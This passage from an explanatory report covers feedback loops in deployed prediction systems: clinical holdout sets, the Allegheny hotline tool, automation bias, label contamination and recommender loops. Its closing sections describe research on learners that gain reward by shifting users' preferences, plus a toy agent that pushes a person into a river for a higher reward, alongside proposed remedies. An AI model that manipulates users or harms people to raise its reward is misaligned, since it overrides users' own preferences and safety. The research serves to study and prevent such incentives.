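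About 5 per cent of the cases counted as bad outcomes were patients who died without an emergency admission. Recording those deaths as "no admission" would have trained the model to rate people at risk of sudden death as low-risk, and might have directed care away from them. The team therefore designed version 4 to predict either an emergency admission or a death.

When the paper appeared in October 2024, national deployment was still to come, and showing GPs the higher score was a proposal.

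### The objection to withholding a score

A holdout set keeps back information that could help a patient, for the benefit of other people, which conflicts with a doctor's duty to use whatever information would help the patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, take this objection seriously, although two of them helped to develop the method. They add that a patient who knew a score was possible would reasonably expect to get one, so a doctor who doesn't mention it may be failing to be truthful.

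Randomised trials are usually defended on the grounds that nobody knows which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. That defence is hard to apply to withholding a risk score from some patients, because a hospital that uses a score presumably believes it helps. If the score doesn't help, the hospital has no reason to keep updating it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend holdout sets by arguing that refusing to use one also harms patients. Without one, the score goes out of date or naive updates distort it, and care suffers for everyone rather than for a small group. Holdout patients also keep access to every treatment. They lose only the score, and a score like SPARRA is one of many pieces of information a GP considers.

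Often, nobody has shown that holdout patients lose anything valuable by being treated without a risk score. Balcarcel and colleagues note that there is little evidence that intensive care models have improved patients' outcomes. If a hospital adopted a score because it predicted well in a validation study, nobody may know whether patients without it do worse. Equipoise might then exist, and comparing the holdout patients with the rest would help to show whether the score benefits patients.

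Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them could be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues conclude that an unbiased holdout set requires random selection without individual consent, which they would consider only where the risk to patients is small. They also warn that selecting patients this way could damage trust in the health service.

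They contrast SPARRA with the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. SPARRA predicts the risk of an emergency admission within a year, which leaves time for a GP to notice a problem in other ways, so they think a holdout set could be justifiable. They think withholding sepsis alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, because a missed case can kill within hours and a patient that ill can't properly consent.

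The more dangerous it is to withhold a risk score, the more dangerous errors in that score tend to be. A hospital that rules out a holdout set for sepsis still has to update the model, and retraining it without accounting for treatment could make it give too little weight to warning signs that staff had been treating successfully.

### Randomising hospitals

Instead of selecting individual patients, a health service can run a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole hospitals, wards or clinical teams to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to test whether a model is safe, because it measures outcomes directly. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would show more deaths in the centres that used the model, however the AUC changed.

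Hospitals that don't use the model can serve as a holdout set for training the next version. Doctors there can give every patient the same standard of care, and they have fewer chances to pick up habits from the score. But patients' care then depends on where they live, and the data from these hospitals must be representative enough to train a model for the others. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales in which general practices adopted a model for predicting emergency admissions in stages, so practices with and without it could be compared during the rollout.

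Trials like these are expensive and can take years. By the end, the model or the patient population may have changed, and the hospital would need another trial for an updated model. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore consider such trials impractical for models that change continually. Comparing outcomes before and after release is much cheaper, but anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new drug or a bad flu season, could account for the difference.

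### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

An ordinary score predicts what will happen to a patient, given the care that similar patients usually received. Prediction under intervention estimates what would happen under a specified treatment. For the transplant patient, it would give one chance of survival with ECMO and another without it.

An estimate of how much a patient would benefit from ECMO is closer to what the doctor needs to know than the patient's risk of death. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a high risk of death may mean ECMO is futile for someone with end-stage heart failure and no prospect of a transplant, while another patient with the same risk could benefit. A rule that refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10 per cent treats these two patients alike. If the model estimated benefit instead, the hospital could offer ECMO to whoever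 would gain most.

Specifying the treatment also removes one source of feedback, because the quantity the model estimates no longer depends on how many patients get the treatment. The estimates are hard to get from ordinary records, however. In the 200-patient example, 26 per cent of treated patients and 28 per cent of untreated patients had a bad outcome, so the treatment appears nearly useless. If the hospital had recorded which patients looked sicker, it could correct this by weighting, as a lender does with random approvals. Sicker patients had an 80 per cent chance of treatment, so each treated one counts 1/0.8 times and each untreated one 1/0.2 times. For the other patients, the weights are reversed.

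- With treatment: (24/0.8 + 2/0.2) / 200 = 20 per cent
- Without treatment: (12/0.2 + 16/0.8) / 200 = 40 per cent

These are the correct risks. But if the doctor's impression was never recorded, no weighting can recover them, and the mistake couldn't be detected from the data. Data from randomised trials avoid this problem, but few trials are large and detailed enough to predict individual outcomes. Weighting can't help in the ECMO case either, because the hospital has no recent records of transplant patients on ECMO.

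Adding treatment as a feature of an ordinary model does not properly account for its effect. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain that doctors treat sicker patients more often, so the model may learn to associate treatment with high risk and raise treated patients' scores.

### Causal monitoring after release

Ansari and colleagues object to permanent holdout sets once a tool is part of normal care, and propose correcting the performance figures instead. They first measured how distorted those figures could become, using a simulation based on a published model that uses hospital records. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they added the treatment with one probability and let it prevent the bad outcome with a second probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the model's AUC dropped significantly, although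 its predictions had not changed.

Their correction estimates how many bad outcomes the model has prevented and adds them back. It needs the effect of the treatment and the proportion of patients who received it before and after release:

effect of the model = (treatment effect × treatment rate) after release − (treatment effect × treatment rate) before release

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and the model raises an alert for 100 of them. Without the model, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 40 of the other 900. After the model is released, staff treat everyone with an alert, and the number of patients treated rises from 50 to 150. Treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, so the model changes the deterioration rate by −0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 = −0.03, which is 30 fewer cases among the 1,000 patients.

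| Measure | True value | Observed after release | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are right | 60% | 30 of 100, or 30% | (30 + 30) of 100, or 60% |
| Share of bad outcomes that had an alert | 60% | 30 of 70, or 43% | (30 + 30) of (70 + 30), or 60% |

Someone who saw only the observed figures would conclude that the model had deteriorated badly. In a further simulation by Ansari and colleagues, the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points. The observed figures for these two measures then differed from their true values by about 65 and 40 per cent, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

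The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment effect. If the hospital in the example believed that treatment lowered the risk by 20 points instead of 30, it would calculate that 50 per cent of alerts were right, and might look for a fault that didn't exist. Hidden differences between patients are again a problem when estimating the effect from ordinary records. The method also assumes that the model influences staff only through its alerts, and that each patient gets a single prediction, which rules out a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

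Even when the correction works, it produces only totals for the whole hospital. It can show that the alerts prevented about 30 bad outcomes, but not which patients would have deteriorated, so it doesn't supply the individual outcomes needed to train a new model. A hospital could use it to decide when an update is necessary, but would still need a holdout set or a reliable estimate of the treatment effect to make the update.

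## Human review of individual decisions

A doctor or loan officer who makes the final decision can overrule a model's risk score. They may know things that are missing from the model's data, and can stop a mistake before it harms anyone. Their judgement may also become training data. If they reach it independently, the next model can learn where the current one is wrong. If seeing the score sways them towards it, the current model's mistakes enter the training data as though somebody had checked them.

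### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For most calls, a worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from county records. The model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove each child from home, and how likely someone is to report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child on either measure. A removal score of 18 or more also flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

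Removal follows an investigation, so the worker's decision affects the outcomes that a later version of the model would train on. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) describes this problem for child-welfare hotlines in general.

After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with a long history in the records could look like one with none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the displayed ones. They studied 11,802 reports for which a score had appeared and the worker could choose whether to investigate. If workers had just followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated families with the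 same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

| Families | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All with a flag | 66% |
| Flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all others | About 30% |

Workers paid attention to the tool. Among families whose correct removal score was 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after it, while the share for all families stayed around 45 per cent.

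Their decisions to investigate families whose scores were too low seem to have been good. Social workers who visited these families in the 11–15 band opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a reanalysis with a slightly different sample, counted only 41 of them. If the 57 per cent in the table comes from a similar number, its standard error is about 8 percentage points, and the difference from 66 per cent could be chance. Compared with similar families that had no flag, mistakenly flagged families had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated, and their investigations were less likely to lead to a case. Neither result met the paper's threshold for statistical significance, but the need for a supervisor's approval may have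 led workers to investigate some families unnecessarily.

The fault also didn't affect families at random. When a family's score was too low, workers may have investigated because of what the caller told them, without noticing the error. The study therefore shows that workers used other information, but not that they could recognise a wrong score. It also can't show what investigators would have found in the families that weren't investigated.

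De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had information from the call, could look up the family's history themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. They ask whether workers hired later would do as well. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the score is still in use, so some of today's staff may never have done the job without it.

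### Better decisions and altered records

Two randomised trials of similar tools suggest that a score can improve decisions when people are free to disagree with it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 children in Colorado. Teams of about five child-protection workers could consult a score for a random selection of families. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

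The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score made it easier to review a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and whether an investigation would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have worked less well. They could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

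Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a score for 4,752 referrals. When supervisors saw the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

If a model predicts foster placement, extra placements make its high scores partly self-fulfilling, even if they look like a good result for the children. In Allegheny County, removals following an investigation fell after the county introduced its screening tool, according to its *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), but other policies changed at the same time. The direction of the distortion may therefore differ between agencies.

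### When people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead someone to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Agreement alone isn't evidence of bias, because the system may be right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a stricter measure, which is how often a person abandons a correct first judgement in favour of wrong advice.

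The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

It is less clear how far such results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. The studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker bias or none. This may explain why the Allegheny workers did relatively well. But a reviewer who must approve hundreds of routine cases a day may be more like the online workers.

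### Learning a machine's bias

Seeing a machine's answers can also change how people judge later cases, before they see its answers to those cases. Glickman and Sharot studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants in total (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

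Another 50 people then worked alongside the network. They gave their own answer to each set, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before this, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. Once they were working with the network, they chose it in an average of 56.3 per cent of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer to that set. In the last of six blocks, the figure reached 61.4 per cent. The average increase was 0.84 standard deviations (d = 0.84), which researchers usually consider large. A group that saw other people's answers showed no significant change (d = 0.10).

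The network exaggerated the original bias because it learned from unreliable answers. Participants had judged only 63 per cent of the sets correctly. When a network can't predict a label from the picture, it can still improve its accuracy by guessing the more common label. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53 per cent of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. When they introduced the same 3-point bias into otherwise correct labels, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. Inconsistent reviewers who lean slightly one way could therefore produce a model that leans much further.

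In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Again, they answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate.

| Algorithm | Change in participants' own estimates | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 points too high | Average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points | 0.28 |
| Always correct | Average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points | 0.32 |

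In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, and their average bias was 5.0 points (d = 0.72). Participants in the main experiment believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about equal. Reviewers may therefore misjudge how much an algorithm influences them.

A third experiment, with 100 people, used pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. After seeing them, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent before. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise (d = 0.46 for the difference between the groups).

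In these experiments, the researchers did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so the loop did not complete a second round. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. Participants saw each set of faces or dots only briefly, whereas a call worker can check a family's file, so the effect might be smaller at a hotline.

### How the model's opinion becomes evidence

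Label contamination occurs when a reviewer who has seen the model's output gives a label that partly repeats it. The next model learns from that label as though it were independent evidence.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements and gets 100 of them wrong, all in one kind of case. Reviewers who don't see the model's answers would be right 90 per cent of the time on every kind of case. When they are shown an answer they would have disagreed with, they adopt it half the time.

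| Reviewers' labels | Without the model's answer | With the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the model | 820 | 910 |
| Wrong in total | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong where the model is also wrong | 10 | 55 |

The labels in both columns are equally accurate overall, but reviewers who see the model's answers make fewer mistakes where the model is right and many more where it is wrong. When reviewers don't see the answers, 90 of the 100 labels for the difficult kind of case are correct, so retraining can fix the model's mistake. When they do, 55 of the 100 labels repeat the mistake, and a new model that learns the majority label will keep making it. Reviewers' agreement with the model also rises from 82 to 91 per cent, which a manager could take as a sign that the model is working well.

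With reviewers this accurate, the mistake persists if they defer to the system in more than 44 per cent of disagreements. In the first of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people deferred to the network in 33 per cent of disagreements. That rate would preserve the mistake if reviewers working alone were right only 70 per cent of the time, because only 47 of the 100 labels would then be correct.

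*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models a feedback loop in which each round of retraining adds some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the current model. Retraining made the classifiers more accurate but also more biased, so rising accuracy does not rule out contamination of the training data. A reviewer who approves every decision in effect adds the model's own labels to that data, but the records list those labels as human judgements.

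Independent opinions would not solve the problem of naive updating in medicine, because clinicians who act on a model's output change the outcomes, as Adam, Chang and colleagues note in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020).

### Protecting independent judgement

An organisation can ask reviewers for a judgement before showing them the score, then let them revise it. The final judgement determines the action, and the first one goes into the training set. Comparing the two shows how often the score changes people's minds. To find out how often it misleads them, the organisation can run exercises with known answers and some deliberately wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did this with ten aircraft-identification tasks, recording participants' decisions before and after the advice.

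Reviewers can judge a case before they see the machine's answer, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence on this approach as mixed. Judging first prevents reviewers from copying the machine's answer to the current case, but Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first and still picked up the machine's bias over time. In the Colorado trial, the score seems to have helped workers decide what to discuss, and a team that saw it only at the end might lose some of that benefit.

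Reviewers can also assess a random sample of cases without seeing a score, and the organisation can store those labels separately for testing and retraining. The control group in Colorado provides such labels. They have the same drawbacks as a medical holdout set. Workers' experience of the score on other cases may influence their decisions, and an agency would find it hard to justify withholding a helpful score for long. Every record needs to show whether the reviewer had seen the score, or nobody will be able to separate the labels later.

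When a reviewer overrides the model, a recorded reason helps developers interpret the disagreement. A call worker might close a case because the caller withdrew the allegation, because the family's history on the screen was wrong, or because another team had just visited. Only the second reason suggests a fault in the tool, and several such notes in a week might have exposed the zeros in Allegheny's data. If developers treated all three as evidence of low risk, they would add errors to the training set.

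Asking reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with the system makes agreeing easier, which could increase automation bias. Requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements too would reduce the difference in effort, but it would add paperwork.

### Choosing 200 cases out of 10,000

A busy system makes far more decisions than people can review. Suppose it makes 10,000 a day and staff can check 200. Of these decisions, 9,000 are high-confidence and 1 per cent of them are wrong, which gives 90 errors. The other 1,000 are low-confidence and 30 per cent of them are wrong, which gives 300. Assume for now that reviewers catch every error in the decisions they check.

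| Cases reviewed each day | Errors found in uncertain cases | Errors found in confident cases | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 6 | 1.8 | 1.4 points |
| 200 uncertain | 60 | 0 | No estimate |
| 100 at random and 100 uncertain | 33 | 0.9 | 1.9 points, from the random half |

Reviewing uncertain cases finds many more errors than reviewing a random sample, and it corrects decisions where a person's help is most likely to matter. But it will never find confident errors. Suppose 50 of the 90 confident errors come from a database fault that makes families with long histories look safe. A random sample of 200 would include one of those 50 cases a day on average, and the chance of including at least one within five days would be over 99 per cent. Someone would still have to notice that the errors had a common cause, which is easier if reviewers record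 their reasons.

Checking only high scores also leaves errors among the low scores undetected. At Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, a worker needs approval to close a flagged case but not to close one with a low score. A supervisor who saw only the requests for approval would learn about possible false alarms but not about children the model had wrongly rated as safe.

Splitting the reviews between uncertain and confident cases seems a reasonable compromise, but the organisation has to weight the results before pooling them. With the split in the table, an uncertain case has about an 11 per cent chance of review and a confident one has a 1 per cent chance. To represent all 10,000 decisions, each reviewed uncertain case has to count about 9 times and each reviewed confident case 100 times, as in the inverse propensity weighting that lenders use. If the organisation instead trains on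 every decision and fills in the model's answer for the 9,800 that nobody checked, 98 per cent of the labels will come from the model.

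## Recommender systems and learners that gain by changing their users

Recommender systems choose the videos, songs or articles a person sees, and they learn mostly from clicks instead of reviewers' labels. Users can click only on what the system shows them, so its rankings shape its later training data. This loop can distort the record of people's tastes and change the tastes themselves. A recommender rewarded in training for clicks over a long period may end up favouring recommendations that make users easier to predict or please.

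### Clicks on what the system showed

Suppose two songs are equally good, and users click on 30 per cent of songs in the top position but only 10 per cent of those further down. Whichever song starts at the top gets three times the click rate of the other. A model that ranks songs by click rate will keep that song first, however often it is retrained, even though the other is just as good. The model also has no click rate for songs that the system never shows.

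In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes to separate the system's influence from those tastes. At each step, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item. Users knew fairly well, but not perfectly, what they would enjoy, and they favoured items near the top of the list. The tenth item had to look 6.3 times as enjoyable as the first for a user to be equally likely to choose either.

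The researchers compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal recommendations based on each user's true tastes. They needed the ideal version because people with similar tastes would choose many of the same items anyway. To measure overlap, they paired each user with the person the system rated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two users have each chosen 50 items and have 10 in common, the overlap is 10/90, or 11 per cent.

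When the researchers trained each recommender only once, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained after every step, all four recommenders raised the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment than they would have with ideal recommendations generally had the most excess overlap.

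Chaney and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of weighting, the approach lenders use with random approvals. Under repeated retraining, it increased enjoyment and reduced the excess overlap. Weighting requires some knowledge of what the system was promoting at the time, so they advise platforms to record information about the recommender in use alongside each user's behaviour. Recording this information takes little effort, and it is hard to reconstruct later.

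### How often researchers test over several rounds

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a method for reducing bias either in a simulation with retraining or on live users. Fourteen used only simulation, seven only live tests, and three both. The review covered two databases and a few other papers, so it may have missed some. But it cites an earlier survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline, without considering model updates.

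A single round of testing can be misleading. The review cites a simulation of a social network's recommendations in which methods that reduced bias at first did not reduce it in the long term.

Of the ten studies that included a live test, seven reported only performance measures such as the click rate, which can rise either because the recommendations have improved or because users have become easier to please. If both versions in a live test train on the same pool of clicks, each also learns from behaviour that the other influenced, much as the algorithm and the analysts in Los Angeles shared one crime record.

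### Detecting an unknown loop with random noise

A platform's engineers may not know that it has a feedback loop. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that predicts which results are news. The model has learned that news results get many clicks. If the search engine features a result because the model rates it as news, the result gets more clicks and an even higher rating. Engineers could test for this loop by no longer featuring such results, but in a large system where many models use each other's output, they can't list every route that feedback could take.

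One method adds a small amount of random noise to each prediction before the system uses it. The noise is independent of everything else, so if later predictions vary with it, the system's predictions must be affecting its later inputs.

1. Compute the ordinary prediction ŷ for each item, draw a small random number ν, and use ŷ + ν in place of ŷ. Record both numbers.
2. In the next period, compute a new prediction for each item.
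3. Estimate the usual new prediction for items that started with the same ŷ, and subtract it. This removes general trends and the tendency of high predictions to stay high.
4. Check whether the remainder varies with ν. If the feedback follows a straight line, its slope β is the covariance of the remainder and ν, divided by the variance of ν. If it follows a curve, a more flexible regression can estimate the shape.

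Suppose results with a prediction of 1.0 usually have a prediction of 1.2 the next day. Those whose published prediction was raised by 0.1 average 1.25, and those whose prediction was lowered by 0.1 average 1.15. The 0.2 difference in published predictions produced a 0.1 difference in the next day's predictions, so β is 0.5. A β above 1 would mean runaway feedback.

The standard error of β is roughly s/(σ√n), where s is the spread of the remainder, σ is the spread of the added noise, and n is the number of predictions. With s = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the standard error is about 0.02, so a slope of 0.5 would be obvious. Halving the noise would disturb users less, but the test would need four times as many predictions to be as precise.

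Wager and colleagues wanted an early warning system because engineers were about to connect one of the search engine's models more closely to others. Their pilot used about 100,000 logged records, half to fit the model and half to simulate feedback. The simulation used about half a dozen rules that increased some of an item's features after a high prediction. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a prediction of 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. The method recovered the approximate shape of the simulated feedback, although the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds an amount to the next prediction. The pilot did not look for feedback from live users, so it does not show that the search engine had a feedback loop.

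The noise method only detects differences between items, so it can't detect an effect of using the model that raises every prediction by the same amount. It also treats the model as fixed and looks for changes in the features. If clicks on one article alter the retrained model's ratings of all articles, comparing articles with different noise would probably miss most of the effect. A platform could instead train a separate model for each region and vary the noise between regions, but it would then have far fewer units to compare.

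### When training favours changing the users

A recommender can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads to the second result. In their terms, a learner (a model in training) has an incentive to change its users if doing so would improve its measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not lead the learner to act on it, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. They worry that developers may not know their training method is hiding an incentive, and may then reveal it through a change that seems harmless.

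In one of two very simple tests, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, so a bad guess now makes the next round easier.

In the other test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so its reward depends on its current and previous moves.

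| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but it lowers the next reward by 1. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has learned to give up current reward to improve its future situation. For a recommender, this would be like showing a reader a less suitable article today because doing so makes the reader more predictable tomorrow.

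Learners with ordinary gradient-based training almost always passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but the replacement step compared learners after several rounds, by which time earlier cooperation had improved their situation. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between replacements.

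Some learners failed even when replacement took place after every round, so a longer horizon can't fully explain the failures. The researchers suggest that correlation between successive moves also matters. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with the higher rewards that earlier cooperation produced. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, had the same problem. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on mostly cooperating, even though it had no replacement step and considered only the current reward. This happened only from particular starting conditions that the researchers had chosen.

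The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner arrives next and gains no advantage itself. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with replacement after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

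Swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system put an article at the top, the user became more interested in its topic, and types of user who liked what they saw visited more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but users' interests also changed sooner and by more. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so their results show that a training method can increase this influence but do not measure how strong it is on a real news site.

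They think swapping failed because the simulated audiences diverged. A recommender that had adapted to one audience then performed badly with another, and swapping mainly slowed its learning.

Companies may create a similar selection step without calling it training. Suppose a platform runs several recommenders for a month, each trained only to predict the next click, and releases the one with the most clicks. This choice rewards any gain in clicks that built up over the month, including gains from changes in users. A reviewer who checks only the training objective would miss this incentive, because it comes from the release decision.

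### What three objectives would choose

Developers can change the objective so that training no longer rewards these effects, by shortening its horizon, penalising changes in users' preferences, or ignoring any gain from such changes. In an invented example that shows how these options differ, a news site can show a reader one of three articles. The table gives the expected clicks from each.

| Article | Immediate clicks | Later clicks because the reader trusts the site | Later clicks because the reader's interests change |
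|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful explanation | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Alarming story | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |

An objective that counts all clicks picks the alarming story, with a total of 0.70. An objective with a short horizon counts only immediate clicks and picks the news report. An objective that counts all clicks except those from changed interests picks the explanation, with 0.55. Adding a penalty of 0.40 for changing the reader's interests to the first objective also makes it pick the explanation, because the alarming story's total falls to 0.30.

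Now suppose the alarming story gets 0.60 immediate clicks. The system selects it under both the short horizon and the objective that ignores changed interests. Neither method rewards or penalizes the change in the reader. The penalty still lowers the story's total to 0.50, so a system that uses it selects the explanation.

A short horizon is the simplest of the three, but it doesn't reward the system for earning a reader's trust. The prisoner's dilemma test showed that it is also less reliable than it looks. And a system with a short horizon can still change people as a side effect of giving them what they want now.

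### Penalising changes in preference

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose estimating, before a recommender is released, how it would change its users. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare the simulated changes with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust.

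They use two such baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which the researchers treat as an approximation of natural change. The penalised objective adds up three values for every item the user chooses:

value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under preferences after random recommendations

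An item scores well only if the user would also have valued it without the recommender's influence. In the experiments, all three values had equal weight.

The test used simulated users who tended to adopt preferences that were easier to satisfy. Users started with similar tastes, and their choices became more predictable in some regions of the space of possible tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon did this, concentrating users in one region far from where they had started. A short-horizon recommender moved them in the same direction, but less.

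| Value of chosen items, judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored highest by the preferences it had helped to create, but almost nothing by users' original preferences. The penalty largely reversed this. It also reduced current engagement by about 30 per cent, which the researchers call slight, though many companies would disagree. Some of the lost engagement had come from changing the users, so the short-horizon recommender may be a fairer comparison. The penalised version's engagement was only about 8 per cent below that recommender's.

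The penalised system was trained to increase all three values, so its higher total is not independent evidence that users were better off. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate preferences. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had measured how much such unwanted influence occurs in practice.

A further test used only the learned model of users for training and evaluation, as a real platform would have to. For the recommender without a penalty, the model estimated a total of 7.17 across the three measures, against a true total of 3.36. For the penalised one, it estimated 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the harmful one's total. A release review could use such estimates to compare candidates, but a fixed pass mark would be risky.

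On a real platform, nobody can observe preferences directly to check the estimates. The method relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and researchers can test only whether the method predicts those choices correctly.

### Ignoring gains that come through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to change users without penalising change itself. They call part of the environment "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers decide which parts are delicate, and the objective then ignores any reward an action produces by altering them.

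An action by a recommender can lead to clicks along several causal paths. A good article may get a click immediately, and it may also change the reader's interests and so lead to other clicks later. A path-specific objective keeps the first path and cuts the second. It scores an action a as

score(a) = expected reward if the system takes action a, while the delicate state Z develops as it would have under a default action

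The system therefore needs an estimate of how Z would have developed under the default. Designers can get one by simulating a recommender they trust, assuming a typical pattern of change, or holding the user's preferences at their current value. The estimate must not depend on the action the system is evaluating, or the incentive would return.

In the paper's example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the shorter path. Taking the long way round earns a reward of 1, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate calculates the reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, though,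 it takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender with this objective has no incentive to make a reader more extreme, but it will serve extreme articles to a reader who has already become more extreme.

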